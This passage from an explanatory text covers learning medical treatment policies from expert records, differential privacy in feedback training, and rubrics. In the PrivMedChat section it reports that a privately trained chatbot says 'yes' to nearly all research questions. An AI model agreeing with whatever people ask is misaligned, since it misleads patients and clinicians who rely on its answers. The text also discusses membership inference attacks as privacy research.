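The simulated worlds used to test ReQueST and DROPJ contained no people. The "real" environments were hand-built games, so the researchers could check the world model against them as often as they liked. Rahtz and colleagues chose the settings for their reward model by trying agents in the "real" environment, and they acknowledge that this wouldn't be possible in a real-world task. On a hospital ward, it would mean treating patients with each candidate policy to see which did best.

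People are also harder to predict than a racing track. On the track, the same steering has the same effect every time, but two patients with similar charts can respond differently to the same dose, and one patient can respond differently from one day to the next. Other people's choices make prediction harder still, and Ren and colleagues' driving scenarios left out other drivers' reactions.

Simulating a conversation mostly means simulating the choices people make in it. A psychiatrist can judge a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user without anyone sending it, because the reply is only text. To judge the reply's effect, she would need a simulated user who reacts as a real one would. If the simulated user calms down too easily, she will approve replies that leave real people in danger, and no later sensor reading will reveal the mistake.

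An accurate patient simulator could show a doctor the dose on day one and, a minute later, the infection on day five, whereas on the ward she would have to wait days. She would still have to judge whether a long series of doses had been a good one. Reddy and colleagues name sequential drug treatment as a task that users may be unable to evaluate meaningfully. They suggest giving users other trained systems to help them, but they did not test this.

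## Learning from records of what experts did

Hospital charts record what happened after doctors gave a dose, including infections and deaths that took days to appear, whereas a simulated patient shows only what the simulator predicts. Learning from these charts puts no new patient at risk and takes little of the experts' time, because they have already done the work. But the charts contain no outcomes for doses that nobody gave, and they often omit the doctors' reasons for the doses they chose.

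### Four uses of the same chart

Suppose a doctor gave a surgical patient two, four and three units of insulin in successive hours. In imitation learning, the learner copies her. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict her dose from the patient's chart and then to give the predicted dose.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers her goal. It looks for a reward *R* under which her policy π* earns at least as high a return, *J*, as any other policy:

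$$J_R(\pi^*)\ge J_R(\pi)\quad\text{for every }\pi$$

If an expert always lowers the dose as the reading approaches 120, the learner may infer that she is aiming for 120. It can then train towards that goal and perhaps reach it more reliably than she does.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes the goal as known and infers the limits she respects. If a larger dose would have brought the patient into range sooner and she never gives it, she may regard it as unacceptable. The method looks for a cost *c* and a budget *b* that would make her policy the best one available:

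$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le b$$

Offline reinforcement learning tries to improve on the clinician's decisions. It uses both the doses and the outcomes recorded in the charts to look for the policy with the highest return, without experimenting on patients.

| Method | What it learns | What it assumes about the records |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The doctor's dose | Her doses were good |
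| Inverse reinforcement learning | Her goal | She pursued the right goal reasonably well |
| Inverse constrained reinforcement learning | Her limits | She avoided doses because they were unacceptable |
| Offline reinforcement learning | A better dose | Some similar patients received that dose, and the chart explains why others didn't |

### Why copying errors build up

A learner that closely matches a doctor's decisions in her patients' records may do much worse when it chooses the doses itself. Suppose it gives six units of insulin where she would have given four. The patient's blood sugar falls lower than she would have let it, and the records contain few examples of what she does at that level. The learner is therefore more likely to make a second mistake, which takes the patient further from its training data.

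Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound. If the learner disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the situations that the expert meets, and each step can cost at most 1, then over *T* steps

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

where *J* is now a total cost, so lower is better. With an error rate of 1% and 24 hourly doses, a learner whose mistakes had no after-effects would make 0.24 mistakes a day on average. If every dose after the first mistake were also wrong, the average would be about 2.8. The bound allows up to 5.76.

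Making fewer decisions limits the damage from a learner's mistakes. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this as a common argument for having a robot carry out several actions before it consults its policy again. A hospital could let the learner set four hours of insulin at a time, but the learner would then ignore the three blood sugar readings taken in between.

The classic remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same paper. The learner first copies the expert's demonstrations. It then acts, and the expert writes down what she would have done in each situation it reached. The developer adds her answers to the earlier data, retrains the learner on the combined set, and repeats the cycle. The learner thus gets examples, rare in a competent expert's records, of how to recover from its own mistakes.

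With enough rounds of training, the extra cost falls to about

$$u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is now the error rate in situations that the learner meets, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When she can put a mistake right within a few steps, *u* is small and the total grows only in proportion to *T*. When she can't, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying. DAgger therefore promises least where a mistake is irreversible.

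The expert can label the situations from her desk, but on a ward they arise only when the learner treats patients and makes mistakes. Old charts don't contain them, so DAgger again requires permission for the learner to act. Ross and colleagues let the expert choose some of the actions in early rounds, which would partly protect patients. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that constant switching between expert and learner makes it hard for the expert to give good corrections, and describes a variant in which she decides when to take over, as the drivers did in Li, Peng and Zhou's experiment.

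A method called GAIL uses an expert's demonstrations without asking her further questions. It trains the learner by trial and error until its behaviour is hard to tell apart from the demonstrations. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that this takes a great deal of interaction with the environment, which can be risky on physical systems. On a hospital ward, GAIL would save the doctor's time but require more experimentation on patients.

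### When old demonstrations are enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes whole courses of treatment instead of single doses, and shows that copying experts can work much better than the older bound suggests.

Suppose a candidate rule would disagree with the doctor at least once in 1% of patient-days. The chance that it matches every dose in 1,000 recorded patient-days is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. With 2,000 patient-days, the chance that any of a million such rules matches every dose is still only 0.2%. The number of doses in a day doesn't affect this calculation. On the other 99% of days, a learner using the rule gives exactly the doctor's doses, so it reaches only situations that the doctor's dosing would also produce. In the worst case, it loses the whole reward on 1% of days.

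For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that with high probability

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here *J* is again a total reward, *R* is the most a whole course of treatment can earn, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, *n* is the number of recorded courses, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If only the final outcome counts, longer treatment doesn't make copying harder. If every hour earns a reward, *R* grows with the number of hours, but the loss grows in proportion to that number, not its square. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, no method that questions the expert live can do better in general.

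This is encouraging for constrained tasks, but it depends on two conditions. First, the expert must follow the same rule, or closely related ones, at every step. If the doctor used an unrelated rule for each hour, DAgger could still help. Second, the expert's choices must be consistent. When an expert varies her actions at random, halving the error can take four times as many records instead of twice as many.

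Most importantly, the expert's policy must be among the learner's candidates. Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking figure, an Atari game, a car game and a task of closing brackets in the right order. The learner's error didn't grow with the length of the task for the walking figure or the Atari game. It grew slightly in the car game and clearly in the bracket task, where longer sequences need a more complicated expert. But each expert was a neural network and the learner had the same design, so it could represent the expert's policy exactly.

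If a doctor lowers the dose because a patient looks frail, and the chart doesn't mention frailty, no rule based on the chart can reproduce her choices. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the resulting error irreducible because neither a better algorithm nor more computation removes it. For one common measure of this mismatch, Foster and colleagues report that the loss is multiplied by the number of steps.

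Copying is also harder when actions vary continuously, because a learner can match a dose of exactly four units but can't match a steering angle to every decimal place. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that on some such tasks the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system recovers from small disturbances. The result covers every method that learns only from the expert's data, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as the learned policy is smooth and simple. In a simulation of an especially hard case, doing nothing eventually worked better than every learned policy. Simchowitz and colleagues found that choosing several actions at once reduced the problem, and they prove that plain copying works if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough. The result on error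 growth does not apply to insulin doses in whole units, but it may apply to a continuous infusion.

### Inferring goals and limits

A learner that knew a doctor's goal might cope better with situations missing from her charts, but the charts never determine the goal completely. A reward of zero for everything satisfies the definition of inverse reinforcement learning, because it makes every policy equally good. More realistic goals are also hard to tell apart from the charts. A doctor who keeps blood sugar around 150 may think that 150 is the best level, or she may prefer 120 but leave a margin because she can check only once an hour. If the hospital bought continuous sensors, only a doctor who preferred 120 would aim lower.

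Inferred limits are ambiguous in a similar way. If doctors never give more than ten units, the reason may be that more is dangerous, that no patient needed more, or that the ordering software stops at ten. The records also can't show a limit that doctors had no reason to approach. A cautious learner can treat every dose absent from the records as forbidden, but it then keeps the doctors' habits along with their ethical limits.

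Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, list further objections to inverse reinforcement learning. Recording many people pursuing one goal is expensive, so the data may reflect the ethics of only a few people. Those people may also be bad at the task. Some norms also depend on earlier events, so a goal based only on the present situation can't express them. A doctor's duty to keep a promise she made to a patient yesterday would be an example.

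### Penalizing departures from ordinary conduct

Wu and Lin's alternative, ethics shaping, separates the task from the ethics. A programmer writes a reward for the task alone, such as fetching milk quickly. The learner also receives records of people pursuing all sorts of other goals, or none, and a bonus or penalty for departing from what those people do:

$$H(s,a)=\begin{cases}-c_n D & \text{if } P_L(a|s)>P_H(a|s)\ \text{and}\ P_H(a|s)<\tau_n\\ \;\;\,c_p D & \text{if } P_L(a|s)<P_H(a|s)\ \text{and}\ P_H(a|s)>\tau_p\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

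$P_L$ and $P_H$ are the probabilities that the learner and the recorded people choose action *a*, and *D* measures how much their choices differ overall. The penalty applies to actions that the learner favours but people almost never take, and the bonus applies to those that people nearly always take but the learner neglects. The designer sets the thresholds, τ, and the sizes of the penalty and bonus, *c*.

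In one experiment, a robot crossed a ten-by-ten grid to reach some milk. Sixteen babies lay on the grid, five of them crying, but the task reward did not depend on them. With ethics shaping, the robot stepped on fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, without taking noticeably longer to learn. It comforted more babies than the simulated people did, because it planned its route to collect the bonuses. In a driving game, the car hit far fewer wounded cats with ethics shaping, with no significant increase in collisions with other cars.

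The method assumes that most human conduct is ethical. The experiments couldn't test this assumption, because the "people" were random walkers programmed to follow ethical rules. In the milk task, they avoided quiet babies and comforted nearby crying ones 95% of the time. In the cat task, the rule put sparing cats ahead of avoiding other cars. Many drivers would reject that order, since the other cars have people in them, but the learner would treat it as ordinary human ethics.

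The premise is plausible for acts that almost everybody avoids, such as stepping on a baby, but it fails wherever a bad habit is common. On a road where most drivers exceed the speed limit, the method would reward speeding. If doctors had routinely given one group of patients too little pain relief, the method would push the learner to do the same. The method also can't distinguish an unethical action from a rare good one. For example, it could penalize a learner for adjusting insulin doses to the individual patient instead of following the sliding scale.

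The formula for $P_H$ makes the problem worse by exaggerating small majorities. It assumes that each situation has one best action, and at Wu and Lin's setting each extra vote multiplies the odds by 19. If 501 people choose one action and 499 choose the other, the odds become 19², or 361 to 1. The learner would then treat a choice that nearly half the people made as very rare. This would seriously misrepresent experts who disagree on principle, such as the three psychiatrists.

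Wu and Lin limit their claim to ethical rules that apply whatever someone is trying to do, and they ask for records from people with varied goals. Hospital charts don't meet that requirement because the clinicians in them are all treating patients under similar institutional pressures.

### Improving on the doctors

Offline reinforcement learning doesn't have to assume that doctors usually chose well, because it can compare the outcomes of their different choices. For that, it needs overlap, the condition that the records contain the actions a new policy would take, in similar situations. If $\pi_b$ is the doctors' policy, then

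$$\pi(a|s)>0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\pi_b(a|s)>0$$

Liu, Qiao and Altinel (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Neurocritical and Neurosurgical Care*, give an example of how records of expert decisions can mislead a learner. Doctors always treat a severe shortage of sodium in the blood with concentrated saline, and some patients fail to improve. The learner associates those failures with the saline. Because it has no record of untreated patients who did worse, it may recommend doing nothing.

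Developers use two main safeguards. They can forbid actions that doctors rarely took in similar situations, or have the learner use pessimistic estimates for anything the records cover poorly. Both keep the learner close to existing practice, which limits how much harm it can do but also how much it can improve on that practice.

Overlap doesn't help if doctors based their decisions on something the chart omits. Suppose they gave less insulin to patients who looked frail, and more of those patients died because they were frail. Among patients with identical charts, those who received more insulin would have survived more often. A learning algorithm could estimate that the higher dose saves lives and select it for frail patients as well. More charts of the same kind would reduce the algorithm's uncertainty without correcting the error.

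### How many patients followed the new policy

Before anyone tries a learned policy, its developer can estimate how patients would have done under it, using records of patients whom doctors treated. This is off-policy evaluation. A common method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen:

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}$$

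$G_i$ is the outcome for patient *i*, and the weight $w_i$ is the product of one ratio per decision. If the new policy recommends exactly one dose at each decision, a single mismatch with the dose the patient received reduces that patient's weight to zero.

Suppose doctors match the new policy half the time at each of ten decisions. The chance that a patient's treatment matches it at all ten is $0.5^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so a database of 10,000 patients would contain about ten such patients. If one of those ten died, the policy's estimated death rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 45%.

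The table repeats the calculation for other rates of agreement and for a full day of hourly doses. It assumes that a match at one decision doesn't affect the chance of a match at the next.

| Agreement at each decision | Patients of 10,000 who match at all 10 decisions | Patients who match at all 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | Almost certainly none |
| 80% | 1,074 | 47 |
| 90% | 3,487 | 798 |
| 95% | 5,987 | 2,920 |

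The more a policy departs from current practice, the less evidence the records contain about it. Policies are much easier to evaluate when treatment involves a single decision. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* describes a system that uses a European registry to choose the first treatment for a stomach infection. Even if doctors' choices matched the system's for only half the patients, those patients would provide direct evidence about its recommendations.

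Other methods of off-policy evaluation use a model to fill in the missing outcomes. The study of blood sugar targets in sepsis worked this way, as Liu and colleagues explain in their critical-care review. The researchers scored their simulated courses of treatment with values estimated from old records, then converted the scores into death rates using the relationship between the two in other records from the same database. This avoids the shortage of matching patients, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the model.

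### The AI Clinician for sepsis

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from records is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The system sorted patients into 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. In an independent database, the researchers found that deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to its recommendations.

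That pattern is weaker evidence for the policy than it seems, because patients who are easy to treat may both receive the expected doses and survive, however good or bad the policy is. Three days of treatment involve 18 decisions, and if doctors had a 50% chance of agreeing with the system on each one, only about one patient in 260,000 would be treated as the system recommended every time.

In their 2019 guidelines, Omer Gottesman and colleagues warned that the quality of such a policy depends on how many patient histories agree with it, a point that Liu, Qiao and Altinel repeat. The same year, Russell Jeter and colleagues questioned whether the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients made clinical sense. These criticisms gave good reason not to treat the policy's estimated benefit as a trial result, though they didn't prove the policy harmful.

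### Diuretics for breathless patients

A later study shows how researchers can avoid these problems. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied loop diuretics, which make the kidneys remove more salt and water. Doctors give these drugs when fluid collects in the lungs, but they differ on when to start and stop them.

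The records covered 36,570 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2015 and 2019 by patients who needed extra oxygen in their first 24 hours. Each day, for up to eight days, the learner chose only whether to give a diuretic. It gained 100 points if the patient left hospital alive and lost 100 if the patient died. The researchers trained it on stays from 2015 to 2018 and evaluated it on those from 2019.

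One study used 243 measurements of each patient to assign them to one of 60 states. In 36 of these, the choice of treatment seemed to make little difference, so the policy left it to the doctor. In 22, the policy recommended what most doctors already did. It differed from the majority in only two, where it always recommended a diuretic and doctors gave one about a third of the time.

The rule of leaving unimportant choices to doctors made the evaluation possible. The effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision, was nearly half the number of stays. When the researchers removed the rule, every candidate policy's effective sample size was below 10% of the data used to check it.

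| Stays in 2019 | Number | Estimated deaths, doctors | Estimated deaths, policy | Reduction in percentage points (95% interval) | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,805 | 6.22% | 5.70% | 0.52 (−0.03 to 1.05) | 3,168 |
| Including either disputed state | 2,152 | 3.80% | 2.22% | 1.58 (0.38 to 2.75) | 550 |

The interval for all patients just includes zero, so the policy may make no difference overall. The study reports a *P* value of .03 for this group, but it comes from a one-sided test, which counts only evidence of improvement. The result for the disputed states is stronger, and those states account for nearly all the benefit, since both rows imply about 35 fewer deaths. But 2.22% of an effective sample of 550 is only about 12 deaths, a small number to base a change in treatment on.

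The medical explanation is also less clear than Lee and colleagues suggest. They argue that patients in both disputed states had high levels of BNP, a hormone that rises when fluid strains the heart, and so might benefit from a diuretic. Average BNP was 540 in one state but 406 in the other, hardly above the overall average of 397. Patients in both states had mild kidney problems, which may be why doctors hesitated to prescribe diuretics. If doctors withheld them for a reason missing from the chart, the estimated benefit could be wrong.

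Lee and colleagues acknowledge this risk, along with the limits of using one hospital and a yes-or-no choice without a dose. They treat the result as a way to find policies worth testing on patients. That seems right, and they handle overlap considerably more carefully than the simple comparison of matching and non-matching patients does.

Researchers still use that comparison. In *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, Li, Liu and Kang (2026) trained a policy to adjust the strength of herbal treatment for an inflammatory bowel disease. Patients were in remission at the next visit 70.0% of the time when their treatment had matched the policy and 59.6% when it hadn't. As with the AI Clinician, the patients whose treatment matched may have been easier to treat. The policy also earned a much higher estimated reward than the doctors (0.552 against 0.063), but the reward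 subtracts points for strengthening treatment unnecessarily, so a policy could score better by prescribing less, even if it prevented no relapses. Li and colleagues say that the policy needs testing on new patients before routine use.

### Trials on new patients

None of these studies shows that patients do better when doctors follow a treatment policy learned from records. To show that, researchers would have to assign some patients at random to the policy and others to ordinary care, as Liu, Qiao and Altinel recommend.

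Some learned policies have been used on patients or released to doctors, not just tested on old records. Wang and colleagues' insulin trial treated real patients, but it had no comparison group, so it can't separate the system's effect from that of being in hospital under close attention. *Enhancing Treatment Decisions for Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* describes a policy for choosing lung cancer drugs. Oncologists can try the policy on a public website, but that doesn't test whether patients benefit from it.

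*Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Songserm, Pitakaso and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-month pilot in Thailand in which a combined health score rose by 23.1 points. But the system helps officials divide a regional budget among programmes such as nutrition and accident prevention, rather than choosing treatment for individual patients.

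The diuretic study's estimates can be used to calculate how large a proper trial would have to be. If the policy cut deaths from 6.22% to 5.70%, a trial with the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level) would need about 65,000 patients. If the estimated fall from 3.80% to 2.22% in the two disputed states is right, a trial limited to those states would need about 3,700. Doctors already disagree about treatment in those states, so equipoise probably exists. At the 2019 rate of admissions, the Michigan hospital could enrol that many patients in under two years if every eligible patient agreed to take part. If the true benefit were half as large, the trial would need more than four times as many patients.

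## Training on confidential feedback

A developer who trains on hospital charts has to protect both the charts and the model, which may have memorized parts of them. There are three kinds of protection, which people often confuse. De-identification removes names and other identifiers from the records. Access control limits who can open the files. Private training limits how much anyone can learn about a particular record from the finished model.

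De-identified records can still leak through a model. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the example of a chatbot user who is a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease. The user takes the drug Azilect and worries that its proposed replacement could cause impulse-control problems. The message contains no name, but a colleague could probably recognize the writer, even if the location were deleted.

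If a developer trains a chatbot on a message from a young engineer with Parkinson's who is worried about impulse control, the chatbot might repeat that worry to a colleague who asks about young engineers with the disease, because large models can memorize rare passages. Even a chatbot that never repeats the message may be open to a membership inference attack, in which someone looks for signs that a particular text was in the training data. If all the messages came from a Parkinson's clinic, a successful attack would reveal the engineer's diagnosis. Restricting access to the training files wouldn't help, because the colleague never has to open them.

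### What epsilon measures

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one record. Take two sets of training data, *D* and *D′*, that differ in a single record. Private training involves chance, so either set could produce many different models. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every group *E* of possible results,

$$P(M(D)\in E)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in E)+\delta$$

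A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The other number, δ, allows for a small chance that the limit fails, often 1 in 100,000.

At an epsilon of 1, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7. If training without the engineer's message had a 1% chance of producing a chatbot that mentions the worry, training with it could raise that chance to about 2.7% at most. At an epsilon of 7, the multiplier is about 1,100, so the formula no longer limits a 1% chance. An attacker who starts 50% sure that a record was in the data can become at most 73% sure at an epsilon of 1 and 99.9% sure at 7 (both figures ignore δ).

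The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a developer treats each hourly insulin dose as a record and trains with an epsilon of 1, the epsilon for a patient with 24 doses can be as high as 24, which is a weaker guarantee. Cho and Sun point out that much earlier work protects only the answer to a comparison, which hides the doctor's opinion but not the patient's chart.

### Scrambling one answer

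The simplest private method, randomised response, protects only the answer. A doctor compares two insulin plans, and a program on her own computer sends the developer her true choice with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

and the opposite choice otherwise. At an epsilon of 1, it sends the true choice 73% of the time. Nobody who reads the stored answer can be sure what she chose, and she doesn't have to trust the developer to keep a secret.

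The developer can still estimate the overall preference because the error rate is known. If 80% of doctors prefer plan A, about 64% of the scrambled answers will favour it. Scrambling shrinks the margin above 50% from 30 percentage points to 14, or 46% of its original size, but doesn't reduce the random variation in the answers. The same precision therefore takes about 1/0.46², or 4.7, times as many comparisons when doctors are closely divided, and nearly 7 times as many when they are split 80–20.

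The table shows how many scrambled comparisons would be worth 10,000 ordinary ones when doctors are closely divided, and what they would cost at $15 for each five-minute judgement.

| Epsilon | True answer sent | Comparisons needed | Physicians' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scrambling | 100% | 10,000 | $150,000 |
| 2 | 88% | 17,000 | $260,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 47,000 | $700,000 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 167,000 | $2.5 million |
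| 0.1 | 52% | 4 million | $60 million |

Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, prove that no analysis of the scrambled answers can avoid this kind of penalty. They also trained a small language model on 38,821 scrambled comparisons of chatbot replies. Before this training, the model won 53.8% of a set of test comparisons. Training with an epsilon of 2 raised the rate to 60.7%, and an epsilon of 0.5 raised it to 55.4%. At 0.1 it was 53.0%, slightly worse than before training, which isn't surprising because at that setting the 38,821 answers carry about as much information as 97 unscrambled ones. A model trained without privacy reached 70.4%, but by a different method, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

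For a constrained task, the bigger problem is that the developer still receives the chart unscrambled.

### Clipping and noise

Developers usually protect the whole record by changing the training procedure. Ordinary training improves a model in many small updates. For each update, the computer takes a batch of records, calculates the change each record would make to the model's settings (the record's gradient, *g*), and applies the average. Private training adds two steps.

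1. The computer limits the length of each gradient to a maximum *C*, by multiplying it by $\min(1,\,C/\lVert g\rVert)$. If *C* is 1, a gradient of length 0.5 stays the same and a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size.
2. It averages the limited gradients and adds random noise in proportion to *C*.

The first step limits how far any one record can move the model, so the developer can calculate how much noise will hide that record's presence. Every update uses some of the privacy budget, and an accounting program tracks the total. After training, people can use the model as often as they like without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as nobody uses the records again.

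Noise makes learning less precise, and clipping gradients can bias it. A record that the model predicts badly tends to have a large gradient, so clipping probably most reduces the influence of unusual patients' charts, which may be the most useful for training.

### PrivMedChat

In *PrivMedChat*, Bhujel (2026) applied this procedure to every stage of training a medical chatbot. The chatbot started as Llama 3, a general language model with eight billion parameters, and first learned to imitate doctors' replies from 174,957 examples in a public collection of doctor-patient conversations. A reward model then learned from 27,410 comparisons, and the chatbot trained against it on 25,968 questions from patients. Software had already replaced identifiers in the conversations with placeholders, but Bhujel still treats the conversations as sensitive because rare combinations of symptoms can identify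 people.

In each pair, the preferred reply was one a doctor had sent, and the rejected reply came from a language model instructed to answer as a non-expert and avoid detailed diagnosis. This method costs almost nothing, but no clinician compared the replies, and nobody else checked that the doctor's was better. For example, one doctor in the collection told the family of a man in a coma never to stop hoping "because miracles happen".

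Bhujel trained versions with epsilons of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The table compares two of them with the original Llama 3 and with a chatbot given the same kinds of training without privacy. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the doctors' real replies, so lower is better. ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording with those replies. The last two columns come from 500 yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research.

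| Model | Perplexity | ROUGE-L | Research questions correct | Correct when the answer was "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 37.3 | 0.133 | 55.4% | 0.6% |
| Trained without privacy | 20.1 | 0.148 | 63.6% | 52.0% |
| PrivMedChat, epsilon 7 | 24.5 | 0.156 | 54.6% | 4.6% |
| PrivMedChat, epsilon 1 | 25.3 | 0.146 | 55.2% | 4.6% |

Bhujel concludes that the method recovers most of the quality lost to privacy. That is fair for wording, since the version with an epsilon of 7 kept about three-quarters of the improvement in perplexity. But it kept none of the improvement on the research questions, answering "yes" to nearly all of them, as the original model did. A chatbot that sounds like a doctor and agrees with whatever people ask is arguably worse than one that does neither.

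No clinicians judged the chatbot's answers either. Automatic checks of 500 replies flagged invented content in 1.4% of them at an epsilon of 7 and in 0.8% without privacy. They flagged harmful advice in 0.4% and 1.2%, respectively. These differences amount to three and four replies. Three other language models also scored replies to 400 questions, and gave PrivMedChat 2.86 overall, compared with 2.40 for a non-private model trained only to imitate doctors. That comparison left out the fully trained non-private chatbot, so it provides little evidence of how privacy affected the quality of the replies.

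The attacks on the models were inconclusive. Six membership inference attacks scored between 51% and 56% against the private versions, and between 52% and 55% against the fully trained chatbot without privacy, on a measure where guessing would score 50%. Bhujel also planted 25 test phrases in the training data and couldn't extract any of them from any model. He attributes the weak attacks on the non-private models to the short training, and says only the private versions come with a guarantee.

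That guarantee is weaker than it looks. The paper defines the total epsilon as the sum over the three stages, but it calculates each stage with the full amount. The version labelled epsilon 7 could therefore have a total of 21. More exact accounting would lower that figure, but probably not to 7, and even 7 is a very loose limit. The guarantee also applies to each training example separately, so a patient who appears in several has less protection.

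### How much privacy has to cost

Cho and Sun use less of the privacy budget by making only the reward model private. An existing language model drafts several answers, and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. The comparisons are used only to train the reward model, so the budget covers a single round of training. This uses less of the budget only if the existing model has not learned from confidential records. Bhujel's model had, so the other stages needed protection too.

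Under simplifying assumptions, Cho and Sun prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most roughly

$$\eta\left(\frac{d}{n}+\frac{d}{n^{2}\varepsilon^{2}}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of comparisons, *d* is how many features the reward model uses, and η controls how far the policy may move from the existing model. The term *d*/*n* is the ordinary cost of limited data, and $d/(n^{2}\varepsilon^{2})$ is the extra cost of privacy. With 10,000 comparisons and an epsilon of 0.1, the privacy term is 1% of the ordinary one. Randomised response at the same epsilon would take 400 times as many comparisons. It is so much more expensive because it adds noise to every answer separately, whereas private training adds noise to averages. In exchange, the developer has to hold the raw records.

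The formula leaves out constants, and they seem to be large. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, relaxing privacy by raising epsilon from 1 to 2 cut the shortfall from 0.043 to 0.020, a much larger change than the formula suggests. The proof also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that comparisons are independent, but hourly charts from the same patient aren't independent.

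Still, the simulations support making the reward model private instead of the policy. When η kept the policy close to its starting point, Cho and Sun's method cut the starting policy's shortfall by more than half, while privately training the policy itself made the shortfall almost five times as large. But with a high η and only 100 comparisons, training the policy directly worked better.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the trade-off between privacy and quality as an open problem, especially when each question depends on earlier answers. A learner that asks a doctor only about unfamiliar patients chooses its questions this way.

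### Permission and the raw files

Differential privacy does not replace a patient's consent or whatever authorization or legal basis HIPAA or the GDPR requires, however low the epsilon. Bhujel does not claim that PrivMedChat complies with either law. If a patient withdraws, differential privacy does not delete her chart, but a low epsilon means that the model would probably have been much the same without her data, which may help the developer's case with a regulator.

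Private training doesn't protect the files it uses, either. The recruiting company Mercor disclosed in late March 2026 that hackers had breached it, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. Mercor traced the breach to malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services, and told Fortune that it was "one of thousands" affected. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. Mercor had not confirmed the amount or that the published samples were genuine.

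By 23 April, contractors and others had filed at least seven class-action lawsuits over the Mercor data breach, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. The suits allege that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor said it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits, had acted quickly to contain the breach and was investigating with outside specialists. Meta paused its work with the company.

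None of these reports mentions patients' charts, and most of the people who say the breach harmed them are the teachers. But a screenshot taken while a doctor compares two insulin plans would also show the patient's chart. Training the reward model privately would not protect the chart from someone who stole the screenshot.

A hospital could reduce this risk by keeping the charts on its own computers, having doctors judge them there, and releasing only a reward model trained with differential privacy. It could also delete the comparisons after training, but then it couldn't combine them with new judgements when the learner's behaviour changed. If it keeps them and retrains, each new version uses more of the privacy budget. Four versions, each with an epsilon of 1, can add up to an epsilon of 4 for any record used to train all four.

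## Expert rules and rubrics applied by a model

Doctors' comparisons of answers go out of date as the model being trained changes, so a developer has to keep buying new ones, and each new set exposes more patient charts. A written standard lasts longer, because once doctors have written down what a good answer contains, a language model can check any number of answers against it, including those from later versions of the model being trained. The standard also doesn't need to mention a real patient.

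The doctors' hours then depend on how many cases they write standards for, not on how many answers the learner produces. Suppose a learner tries 16 answers to each of 3,500 medical questions. Having physicians judge all 56,000 answers once, at five minutes each and $180 an hour, would cost $840,000. Having them write a standard for each question would cost $315,000 if each standard took half an hour (an invented figure), and grading further rounds of answers would take no physician's time.

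The grading model still has to read the answers, so if they discuss real patients and the model runs on another company's computers, the hospital needs permission to send the answers there.

### Four kinds of written standard

| Standard | Example for insulin | What applies it |
|---|---|---|
| General principle | Prefer the reply that is less likely to harm the patient | A language model |
| Case-specific rubric | For this patient, 5 points for rechecking blood sugar within the hour | A language model |
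| Checkable answer | The hospital's formula gives four units | An ordinary program |
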